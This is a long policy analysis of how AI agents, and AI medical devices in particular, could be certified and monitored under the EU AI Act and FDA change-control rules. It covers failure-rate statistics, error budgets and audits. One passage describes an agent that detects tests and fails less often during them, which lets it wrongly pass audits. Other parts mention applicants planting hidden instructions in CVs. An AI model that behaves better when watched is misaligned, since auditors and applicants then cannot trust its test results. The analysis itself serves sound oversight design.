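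The driving rules require a manufacturer to show that its vehicle is safe within the domain as well as that it handles the boundary safely. Kaptein and colleagues similarly treat runtime policies as one layer among several and don't claim that these policies make an agent good at its job. An envelope is best at ruling out things the agent must never do, and it reduces the range of situations that the provider has to test. The provider still has to assess how well the agent works within that range by sampling situations and measuring failure rates.

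### Relying on an envelope under the Act

Kaptein and colleagues relate their framework to several of the Act's requirements. They present the continuous comparison of violations with the budget as risk management under Article 9, the record of each decision as logging under Article 12, and the pause for approval as human oversight under Article 14. Requiring a documented purpose and owner before an agent can run helps meet the duties on transparency and documentation. The rules on sensitive data offer some protection against manipulated inputs, which Article 15 covers. They add that the framework can't supply the calibration that would make claims of compliance credible. They don't discuss whether a conformity assessment could be based on an envelope.

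The Act does not mention operating envelopes, but its existing provisions allow for them. A system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so a provider can include the operating limits there. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and a block that the agent can't bypass does this. Annex IV already requires a description of the connected software and the oversight measures. The software company could therefore include its catalogue, policies and results for all 192 cases in the technical documentation as evidence.

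The company could not use the operating limits to replace other evidence, because Article 15 requires the system to be accurate and robust within them. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse, so the company must consider a recruiter who keeps rewording a request until the engine allows it. Limits that were documented but not enforced would be very weak evidence of conformity.

The law is less clear about lasting changes that stay within the limits. A new order of permitted tool calls is normally an output of the system that the provider assessed. An agent with a memory is harder to classify, because its provider can limit how far the memory will shift its behaviour without being able to predict the direction. Nannini and colleagues ask whether such drift is "foreseen" under Article 3(23), and whether it can count as a series of pre-determined changes under Article 43(4). The Commission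 has not answered either question. Nannini and colleagues do see a procedural route in the quality management standard, EN 18286, under which a provider can treat changes from learning as planned maintenance if it documents the changes and the expected performance in advance.

A provider should be able to rely on an assessment of a bounded operating envelope if it has tested the agent at the envelope's limits. The software company might let the agent store up to 50 notes per store, all about opening hours and shifts and none about people. It could then test the agent with an empty memory and with 50 notes chosen to be as misleading as possible. If the agent met the requirements both times, the company could fairly claim to have foreseen the effects of the memory, though an unlucky combination of 20 notes might still cause it to fail them. Adding a thirteenth tool, by contrast, would change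 the envelope, and the company would have to check whether this was a substantial modification.

Under the driving rules, the approval authority sets the criteria for passing automated parking and can demand extra scenarios. The Act has no such safeguard for hiring systems, so the software company would define its own envelope, choose the tests and decide whether the agent had passed. No harmonised standard yet defines an adequate envelope, so the company also could not rely on a presumption of conformity. Still, an outsider could check this kind of claim quite easily. A market surveillance authority that doubted that the rule on health data held could give the agent a cover letter like the one in the example and see whether the bakery gets an email.

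## A proposal to certify a failure rate with an expiry date

An operating envelope can rule out certain harms, but it doesn't establish how often an agent does its job badly within those limits. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), John deVadoss proposes that providers certify that frequency. DeVadoss argues that the Act treats conformity as a property, which the provider checks before the sale and again only after a substantial modification, and would make it a rate instead. For example, the software company would claim with 95% confidence that its recruitment agent mishandles fewer than 1% of applications of a stated kind. The claim would lapse after 15,000 applications.

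The contrast is slightly overstated, because Articles 9 and 15 apply throughout a system's life and notified bodies' certificates do expire. But it fits hiring systems, whose self-assessments never expire, and deVadoss is right that the Act doesn't specify how confident a provider must be.

### What 299 clean runs prove

Suppose the company runs its agent on 299 independent test applications and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The company can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that this agent is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 1%.

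For a limit τ, the company needs at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − τ) clean runs, which is roughly 3 ÷ τ.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them at 300 applications a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Almost 2 years |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | About 190,000 years |

The last row isn't entirely unrealistic. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents aviation as a model for AI regulation, and aviation allows critical functions such as flight control a failure probability of one in a billion per hour.

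A single failure raises the number of runs required for a 1% limit from 299 to 473. A test that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A sensible provider would therefore plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many failures to allow.

### The claim, part by part

The proposal builds on what deVadoss calls a *delegation contract*. The contract consists of a frozen configuration, a claim about its failure rate under stated conditions, and an executable rule that withdraws the claim when its assumptions no longer hold. Formally, the claim is κ = (a, q̂, τ, α, β, H, π_f, Π).

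| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | The configuration digest, a fingerprint of the exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits | The version on sale since 1 March |
| q̂ | The declared mixture of tasks | 98% readable CVs, 2% unreadable scans |
| τ | The failure threshold | 1% |
| α | The certification level, the highest accepted chance of certifying an agent that fails at rate τ or more | 5% |
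| β | The monitoring level, the accepted chance of a false alarm later | 5% |
| H | The horizon, counted in tasks | 15,000 applications, about a year |
| π_f | The fallback | A recruiter screens by hand |
| Π | The class of policies that the deployment may follow | The agent may invite applicants but not reject them |

If tasks of type c make up a share q_c of the work and fail at a rate p_c, the overall failure rate is the weighted average p̄(q) = Σ q_c p_c. After k failures in n test runs, the auditor calculates the highest failure rate that still fits the result:

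U(k, n) = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

The agent passes if U is no higher than τ. With no failures, the formula simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n), which gives 0.997% for 299 runs. Most of deVadoss's examples use 400 runs, a 5% threshold and 97.5% confidence, so an agent passes with up to 11 failures.

These formulas are standard statistics, to which deVadoss adds an analysis of how a company might exploit them, with five simulations. None of the simulations involves a real agent, so the results illustrate the mechanisms but don't show that they work in practice.

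### Where the inference breaks

The calculation assumes independent runs. Suppose the company wrote only 23 applications and made 13 versions of each, which also gives 299 runs. Versions of the same application tend to pass or fail together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual correction, a "design effect" of 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 7, and the 299 runs count as about 43 independent ones. They support a limit of about 7% instead of 1%. The correction is only a rough guide when no run fails, and the company can't estimate ρ from such a test. Tests often reuse applications or requests this way. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break EU law, derives its 600 requests from 60 originals and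 widens its margins of error to account for this.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related difficulty, which is that an agent may attempt a task repeatedly. In its example, a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent has tried each step ten times without success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An applicant who submits forty CVs with hidden instructions is also making repeated attempts, and would have a better chance against an agent that remembers the earlier ones.

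**A different mix of tasks** can change the overall failure rate even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of readable CVs and 8% of unreadable scans. If 2% of the test CVs are unreadable scans, the overall rate is 0.65%. On the day when 40 of 212 CVs were scans, it would have been 1.9%.

The company declares the mixture of task types itself, so it gains by declaring an easy one. To discourage this, deVadoss would compare the declaration with real traffic and charge a penalty of λ times the score Σ(q̂_j − 1{c = j})², averaged over the tasks that arrive, where 1{c = j} is 1 if the task is of type j and 0 otherwise. An honest declaration gives the lowest expected score. Without a penalty, simulated companies declared the true mixture in only 2.4% of 500 cases, and those whose agents really exceeded the threshold had a 45.7% chance of certification. With λ at ten times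 the value of a certificate, that chance fell to 0.2%.

This is clever, but the formula is flawed because an honest declaration doesn't score zero when tasks vary. With the eight task types in the simulation, it scores about 0.78 on average, so an honest company would pay nearly eight times what its certificate is worth. A regulator would have to refund that amount, which it could calculate from the traffic. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated result. Under the guarantee, a company at the same setting could still hide up to 4.9 percentage points of excess failures, nearly the whole 5% threshold.

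An agent may behave better when it detects a test. In deVadoss's calculations, an agent with a true failure rate of 6% recognises every test and fails 60% less often during tests, so it wrongly passes the 5% threshold 74% of the time. The proposed remedy is a sealed audit. Before any work arrives, the auditor randomly selects future tasks and publishes an encrypted commitment to the selection. The auditor later reviews those tasks and reveals the selection. Because the agent can't know which tasks will be reviewed, its chance of wrongly passing falls to 0.2%.

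A sealed audit needs real applicants, but conformity assessment happens before the agent is sold. Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions under Article 60, so a company could run a sealed audit during a supervised trial with one retailer. Otherwise the audit has to wait until the agent is on the market.

**Failures that nobody recognises.** A provider that runs thousands of tests will probably have another AI model grade them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold for the grader's mistakes:

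α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Here α is the failure rate that the provider wants to rule out, TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. If the grader catches 60% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a limit of 1% becomes 0.6%, and the provider needs 498 clean runs instead of 299. If the grader catches no failures, more runs don't help. A grader that looked at one application at a time would not have flagged any of the eleven former employees whom the agent ranked on their old appraisals. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a grader's error rate can depend on the action sequences it reads, so the correction doesn't automatically apply to a new version of the agent.

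An average failure rate can hide severe harm to a small group. In one of deVadoss's examples, an agent fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases with a 5% threshold passes the agent 85% of the time. A reliable result for the group itself requires testing 312 of its members, or 31,200 cases drawn at random.

Before sale, the company writes the test applications itself, so it needs only 312 for the group, not 31,200. In an audit of real applicants, it would have to wait two years for 31,200 applications, even if it reviewed only the 312 from the group.

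Rare and serious failures, such as revealing an applicant's illness to a former employer, need more than random sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof. Suppose the control program makes disclosure impossible except in the 2% of tasks where the agent has read health data. To certify a limit of one disclosure in 10,000 tasks, the company needs 598 clean runs from that 2%, instead of 29,956 from all tasks. This is probably the best reason to combine an operating envelope with a failure rate.

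Testers can also try to provoke the failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the harm rate is 0.1%, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts. Those percentages are illustrative, and somebody would have to measure them for hiring agents. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of whether a system is safe.

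### Error budgets for repeated certification

The software company will want to certify each new version of its agent. If an unacceptable agent has a 5% chance of passing each time, fourteen attempts give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. An *error budget* limits the chance of wrongly certifying an agent over the whole series, and deVadoss compares three ways of dividing it among the attempts.

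Under *halving*, each test gets half the error allowance of the one before. Under *fixed reset*, every test gets the full 5%, which deVadoss describes as current practice. Under *α-investing*, each test uses up some of the allowance, and the company regains part of it when a version passes. In the simulation below, a company seeks certification 24 times. About 70% of its versions fail 2% of the time, and the others fail 5% of the time, exactly at the threshold.

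| Method | Acceptable versions certified | Series with at least one wrongful certification | Wrongful share of certifications (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Fixed reset | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving protects applicants well but soon makes it impossible for even a good agent to pass. The paper favours α-investing over fixed reset, although fixed reset did slightly better in all three columns. The argument for α-investing is that it guarantees a wrongful share of at most 5%, even for a company that keeps submitting bad versions. Fixed reset has no such guarantee, and a company whose versions were all unacceptable would still get one through occasionally.

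A company could also get around a budget by splitting one product into several, each with its own budget, so deVadoss would set one budget for the whole company and let it divide that among its products. The Act has nothing similar. Under internal control, a provider could test a model update seven times and file only the last result, without anyone else knowing about the first six.

### Expiry, monitoring and the cost of the fallback

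The statistical claim expires because the applicants, the tools and the job market drift away from the test conditions, and a date forces somebody to check. Once the horizon H has passed, or the monitor has raised an alarm, the agent must hand over to the fallback until it passes a new audit. The paper has no formula for H. A retailer that hires students every summer might need a new audit before each season, while an employer whose hiring varies less could wait longer.

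deVadoss relies on negligence per se to give the date legal force. Under this American doctrine, breaking a safety rule can itself establish negligence. A provider that kept its agent running past H would break its own filed terms. In the EU, the legislature or a standard would first have to require such terms.

Monitoring has to catch whatever goes wrong before the expiry date. In deVadoss's simulation, the failure rate started at 2% and jumped halfway through a stream of 2,000 tasks. When it jumped to 20%, the monitor detected the change every time, after 55 tasks on average. When it jumped to 8%, still well above the 5% threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the streams. At 300 applications a week, the retail chain could use an unacceptable agent for more than three weeks without an alarm.

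The last part of the proposal is a measure of loss that includes the fallback:

total loss = number of failures + f × number of tasks that the fallback handles

The cost f is expressed as a fraction of the harm of one failure. If the agent fails at a rate p₁ and the fallback at p_f, switching to the fallback reduces total loss only when f is below p₁ − p_f. In the simulation with the jump to 20%, withdrawing the agent cut failures from 220 to 41. A regulator that counted only failures would judge this a great success, but at f = 0.20 the total loss was slightly higher than if the agent had continued.

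By counting the applications left to recruiters, the measure would reveal whether the recruitment agent was lowering its failure rate by passing on every difficult one. But it is a poor test of whether a hiring agent may stay in use, because it adds the retail chain's cost of manual screening to the harm borne by applicants. That sum could justify keeping a discriminatory agent because recruiters are expensive, whereas Article 20 requires the provider to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system whatever the alternative costs.

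### The configuration digest and substantial modification

The paper states that the digest "operationalizes" substantial modification, because any change to the digest counts as one. This test is simple to apply, since a computer can compare two digests in a moment. But under the Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Comparing digests cannot establish either condition.

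| Change | New digest? | Substantial modification under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| It installs a new document reader after the tests it planned in its file | Yes | No, if the reader passes |
| An agent with a memory saves a note on a store's opening hours | Yes, if the digest covers the memory's contents | No, if the provider planned and tested for such notes |
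| The retailer starts using the agent for promotions | No | Almost certainly |
| Recruiters stop approving rejections | No | Probably |
| A supplier changes what the travel-time tool returns | No, if the tool keeps its name and version | Unclear |

Taken literally, the rule could therefore require a new assessment every time an agent saves a note, yet not require one when the retailer switches to promotions. That gap exists partly because, as deVadoss concedes, a program that compares digests detects only declared mismatches, not "unknown assumptions". The declared mixture might reveal the promotions if someone compares it with real use.

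The digest still has a more modest use. A new digest shows that the old test results belong to a different configuration, so the company should decide whether they still apply and record why. This decision concerns the results' validity as evidence, while legal validity would still depend on Article 3(23). The CERRE paper on evolving systems suggests that guidelines could support their general criteria with quantitative thresholds where feasible. A digest would fit well with that approach, because a change in it would prompt a retest, and the result would help determine whether the change to the system was substantial.

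### Whether the Act can accept a tolerated failure rate

A tolerated failure rate is compatible with the Act in principle, though some readers will object to certifying that an agent wrongs fewer than one applicant in a hundred. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare their system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, which would be pointless if only flawless systems could comply. Article 9(8) also requires tests against probabilistic thresholds. However, Article 9(5) restricts how a provider can use a tolerated failure rate.

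According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, which a single average can't show. In deVadoss's formulas, misreading an opening hour and disclosing an illness each count as one failure. The paper calls severity weights a straightforward extension, but a weighted average would still let a company offset a few disclosures with very accurate opening hours. The software company would need a separate limit for each hazard and more test runs for the serious hazards.

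A 1% limit also doesn't release the company from its duty to reduce risks through design. If its agent fails 0.8% of the time and the company knows how to halve that rate, it must still do so.

The Act also sets no figures. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies, and a statistical test to check afterwards that the system meets it. Separating the political decision from the measurement is sensible. Their test is less useful here because it measures how a neural network's confidence scores respond to small random changes in the input, whereas an agent can fail by choosing the wrong tool for an ordinary application.

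*Governance-as-Code* (2026) leaves more to the provider. The minimum pass rate is either a floor for the field or the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation minus a declared tolerance, whichever is higher. With a floor of 98% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a company that claimed 99.5% would have to reach 98.5%, and one that claimed 97% would still have to reach 98%. The minimum therefore depends mostly on the floor, and nobody has yet set one for hiring.

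Leaving the method to providers invites what Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call "risk hacking". They worry mainly that companies will use calculations to escape the high-risk category, but providers certifying a failure rate would face the same temptation. The software company could meet almost any limit by defining "failure" as a crash. Gasiola and colleagues think fundamental rights and quantification can be reconciled if severity comes first. For hiring agents, a standard or an authority should at least define the serious failures and set their limits. Providers could then choose thresholds for the rest.

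The monitoring that Article 72 requires after the sale could supply the data, and Article 9(2)(c) requires the results to be used in risk management. Each week, the company could set aside a random sample of 15 of the retail chain's 300 applications and have an independent recruiter screen them without seeing the agent's results. Twenty weeks without a failure would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for real applicants.

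Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take almost four years, by which time the company would have replaced the model several times. Pooling data from twenty similar customers would cut this to ten weeks, but only if they all used the same configuration and the company also reported each customer's results separately. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says that deployers "may" provide data, so the company should secure access in its contracts. The Commission could help by including the sample size, the confidence level and an expiry date in its planned template for monitoring plans.

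## Planned changes to AI medical devices in the United States

A certified failure rate applies to one frozen configuration, so a company that updates its agent every month would have to repeat the certification each time. Medical device manufacturers in the United States can avoid some of this repetition because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise certain future changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later release those changes without another application.

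The FDA raised the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. According to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans emerged as early as 2020. Congress expressly authorised them in December 2022.

### What Congress allowed

To get *premarket approval*, which the riskiest devices need, a manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective. Many other devices need *clearance*, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. After approval or clearance, a large enough change to the device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) waives that submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan. A plan is therefore useful only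 for changes that would otherwise need a submission.

The FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective "without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. The condition also means that if an update fails its tests, the manufacturer can fall back on the version already on sale, which the FDA has found adequate.

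A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the planned changes. Since substantial equivalence requires the same intended use, a plan can't turn software that estimates surgical risk into software that decides who gets an intensive care bed. The FDA may add conditions, such as performance requirements for the changes, suitable labelling, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

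Section 515C also requires a competitor that seeks clearance by comparison with the device to use the version that the FDA originally authorised, rather than one that the manufacturer later changed under its plan. Otherwise, the next product could be cleared by comparison with a version that included a series of updates the FDA had never examined individually.

The details are in non-binding guidance. The FDA finished it in December 2024, and Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reported that the final text added a section on version control. This matters because a hospital needs to know which version of a device produced a given score. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It covers AI devices that reach the market through approval,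 clearance or De Novo classification, a route for new types of device with no predicate. Other countries may follow, since RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for predetermined change control plans.

### A plan for the surgical risk score

The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The hospital's System A, which overestimated the surgical risk of patients over 75 by half until its vendor recalibrated it, can illustrate all three. The plan below, including its figures, is invented and assumes that the vendor has clearance to sell A in the United States.

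The *description of modifications* allows the vendor to recalibrate A's scores once a year using data from recent patients, but not to add new kinds of input, include children or predict a different outcome.

The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining, the tests and how the update reaches users. In this plan, the test patients come from at least five hospitals, and the vendor has used none of them for the recalibration. For each age group, the vendor divides the number of complications A predicts by the number that occurred, so a perfect result is 1. The update passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this ratio lies between 0.85 and 1.15 in every group, and if A is no worse than before at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

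Suppose the test includes 5,000 patients over 75, of whom 400 have complications. The old version predicts 600, a ratio of 1.5. The new version predicts 410, a ratio of 1.03 with an interval from about 0.94 to 1.13, so it passes for this group. If the vendor had tested only 500 such patients and found 40 complications where the new version predicted 41, the ratio would have been the same, but the interval would have run from about 0.79 to 1.46. The update would have failed because the vendor had too little evidence. Since the vendor fixed this rule before seeing any results, it can't decide afterwards that 500 patients were enough.

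The *impact assessment* compares the device with and without the changes, weighs the benefits against the risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It should also cover the combined effect of several changes. For A, the main benefit is a more accurate score, and one risk is that some older patients lose the extra caution that a high score used to bring. A good assessment would also mention that other hospital software may use thresholds based on A's score. Otherwise, A can pass every test in the plan and still delay the alarm on the ward.

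| What the vendor wants to do with A | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the results screen | It records the change and needs neither a plan nor a submission |
| Release a recalibration that passed the tests | It follows the plan and needs no new submission |
| Release a recalibration that failed for patients over 75 | It can't do so under the plan, so it keeps selling the current version |
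| Add blood test results as an input | It needs a new submission if this could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Sell A for deciding who gets an intensive care bed | It needs a new submission, and no plan could have covered this |

A vendor that departs from its plan, for example by releasing the failed recalibration or skipping the test on older patients, loses the waiver for that change, and the ordinary rules apply. If those rules require a submission and the vendor releases the change without one, it is selling an unauthorised version of its device, and the FDA can take enforcement action. The vendor can't avoid this by rewriting the plan on its own, because the FDA accepts plans only as part of a submission.

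### Updates wait for a test, and action sequences don't

A plan of this kind would work well for replacing the language model in the software company's recruitment agent. The stricter competitor's rule that a new model must first pass the old tests is already a rough modification protocol, but it would need fresh test applications, a rule for small groups, and a statement of what the new model could make worse. The software company could plan similarly for a new document reader or a thirteenth tool, as long as it can name the type of tool and what the agent may do with it.

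The FDA also reviews the plan itself and can send back a vague one before the device goes on sale. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system judges for itself whether it described a planned change well enough. Copying the three parts of the American plan into a technical file would therefore reproduce the plan's contents without the outside review.

The approach fails for the agent's choice of tools during a task. A vendor finishes a recalibration before any patient's score depends on it, so the vendor can withhold it until it passes. But when the recruitment agent cannot read a scan and uses old appraisals instead, the new sequence of steps has no version number or release date, and nobody can withhold it because it is already affecting an applicant as the agent creates it.

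More computing power wouldn't solve this. To test the sequence the way the vendor tests a recalibration, the company would need many other applications on which the agent follows the same sequence. But the agent chooses the sequence, and it may search the web on the next unreadable scan. Forcing it to use the appraisals would show how well that sequence works, though not when the agent would choose it.

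The company can still set the agent's operating limits in advance, because they apply even to sequences of steps that nobody has seen. A plan for updates should therefore include a check that the limits still hold with the new model.

This approach is more promising for memory. Instead of letting the agent use new notes on the next applicant, the company could store them separately, test the agent with them on a fixed set of applications once a month, and release them only if the results stay within the planned limits. The agent would then change at most twelve times a year instead of drifting gradually. It would learn more slowly, and a test of 5,000 applications could still miss a bias that affects one store. But the company would know what changed and when, and could restore the previous month's memory.

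### Generative and agentic devices

Most of the FDA's experience is with software that takes a defined input, such as a scan, and returns a defined output. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024. In its questions for that meeting, the FDA (2024) noted that such products can be intended to give different outputs for the same input. The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA, it considered the devices' risks and possible safeguards, including evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

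On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft guidance, and according to the FDA's notice, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the next twelve months.

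The paper suggests judging a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In increasing order of independence, a function may give information, direct someone to act, act under supervision or act alone. Among the FDA's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than autonomously starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. The FDA would also look at how a conversation is likely to develop. A chatbot that begins with general information may end up telling a patient what to do, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make that advice less directive.

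Such a test of realistic behaviour would suit the general assistant in Ghent better than one based on its supplier's brochures.

For evidence before sale, the paper proposes an approach based on how doctors are assessed. Doctors can't be tested on every patient they might meet, so they pass examinations, work under supervision and face later checks. A generative device would similarly go through standard tests and then a trial in realistic conditions. The analogy is useful but gives the software too much credit. Examiners know roughly how a doctor who passes a pharmacology exam will handle an unfamiliar prescription, but they have far less reason for such confidence about a language model.

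The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the proposed tests cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, with an additional domain only for agentic devices. According to Innolitics, that domain covers whether the device plans within its safety limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for a human check before irreversible actions. The general tests include repeated runs, reworded requests and attempts to insert hidden instructions, and excessive refusals count as failures.

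All of these tests apply to the device as users will receive it, with its prompts, tools and safeguards, and not to the language model alone.

The FDA has not proposed a separate framework for agents, but it asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that many agents may not be medical devices. The FDA may have no authority over an agent that drafts clinical notes or contacts patients, but it would have authority over one that controls another medical device.

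*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) makes the most important criticism of the paper, which is that it discusses how to test a device but not how a manufacturer should decide what the device has to achieve. The vendor of System A can compare predicted complications with actual ones, but two good doctors might disagree about half the steps taken by an agent that plans a patient's care over several weeks. A preset acceptance test is only as good as the standard behind it, which is a problem in hiring as well as medicine.

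The products that have reached the FDA so far are more modest than the paper's title suggests. MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes one, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both accounts may be true, since a device can be cleared before it is sold. UpDoc pairs a conversational language model with a deterministic protocol, and a clinician supervises it. This design largely avoids the problem of runtime composition by leaving the critical decisions to fixed rules.

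### When the model's developer makes the change

A change plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when an update goes out, but many generative AI devices depend on a language model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model, the device may use the new version in patients' care before its manufacturer has tested it or heard about it.

In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. It is considering controls ranging from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Change plans are one option for updates that a manufacturer can anticipate, but the FDA acknowledges that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance. After a change, the manufacturer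 could repeat the tests it passed before sale and compare the results.

Innolitics, which prepares FDA submissions for device makers, asked the agency in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced model change. The test would probably catch a sudden, general deterioration, but it would be much less reliable for a change that affects one kind of patient, unless it includes enough of those patients. As with the recruitment agent's tools, a contract that fixes the version is the better protection, because it lets the device maker test a new version before release.

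The paper also suggests a way around model developers' secrecy. A developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA about its model's architecture, training data and known failures, along with its commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their submissions without seeing it. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

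This scheme would help the software company, which can't find out what its model's training rewarded. But under internal control, no regulator would receive the model developer's secrets before the sale. The FDA suggests that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful.

### Accepting less certainty before sale

The paper asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. It considers three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests at set times and after certain events, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model. Repeating the tests would fill a gap that Lenz identifies in the current quality management rules, which require new verification when a device's design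 changes but not when the device gets worse without a design change.

Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It says a study before sale captures one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet, while monitoring shows how the device works in actual use. Innolitics expects to benefit from a lighter burden on its clients, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument has some force for agents, whose unusual sequences of steps may appear only in use.

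Monitoring is much weaker for rare and serious errors. Suppose a device handles 10,000 cases a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000, while independent clinicians review 50 random cases a month. On average, they will take 20 months to find the first dangerous error, and by then the device will have made about 200. If the error occurred in one of every ten cases, the same review would find about five in the first month. Monitoring can therefore replace some evidence about common, reversible mistakes, but a manufacturer should still have to rule out dangerous ones before patients are exposed to them.

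Another of the paper's suggestions, *shadow deployment*, can also remove part of the uncertainty without exposing anyone. The device works on real cases while staff treat patients without seeing its output. The recruitment agent could run this way at the retail chain for twelve weeks, on about 3,600 real applications, while recruiters made every decision themselves. The company would see which tools the agent combined when scans were unreadable and whom it would have rejected, but not how applicants respond to the agent's emails, because the agent wouldn't send any.

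Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to make up for some uncertainty beforehand, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

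## AI medical devices under two EU regulations

A manufacturer that changes an AI medical device answers to one agency under one law in the United States, but in the EU it will answer to two laws: the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since 2021, and the AI Act, whose rules for devices begin to apply in August 2028. Each EU law has its own test for when a change needs a new check. Because the tests only partly overlap, ordinary software updates are awkward to handle, and agents are harder still.

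### What the notified body examines

The device regulation sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and class III if a wrong decision could kill the patient. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must assess the device before sale. That requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act, as the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) explains in guidance it wrote with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance isn't binding.

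The manufacturer follows a single procedure, set by device law. The notified body audits the quality management system, reviews the technical documentation and checks the AI Act's essential requirements in the same assessment. This is far more outside scrutiny than the recruitment agent gets, but for the middle risk classes the notified body reviews only a sample of the files. Before it issues a certificate, it has to review the file of only one representative device in each category of class IIa products, or in each narrower group of class IIb products. MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to AI devices. A company with six class IIa systems in the same category could therefore get its certificate after the notified body had reviewed the file of only one.

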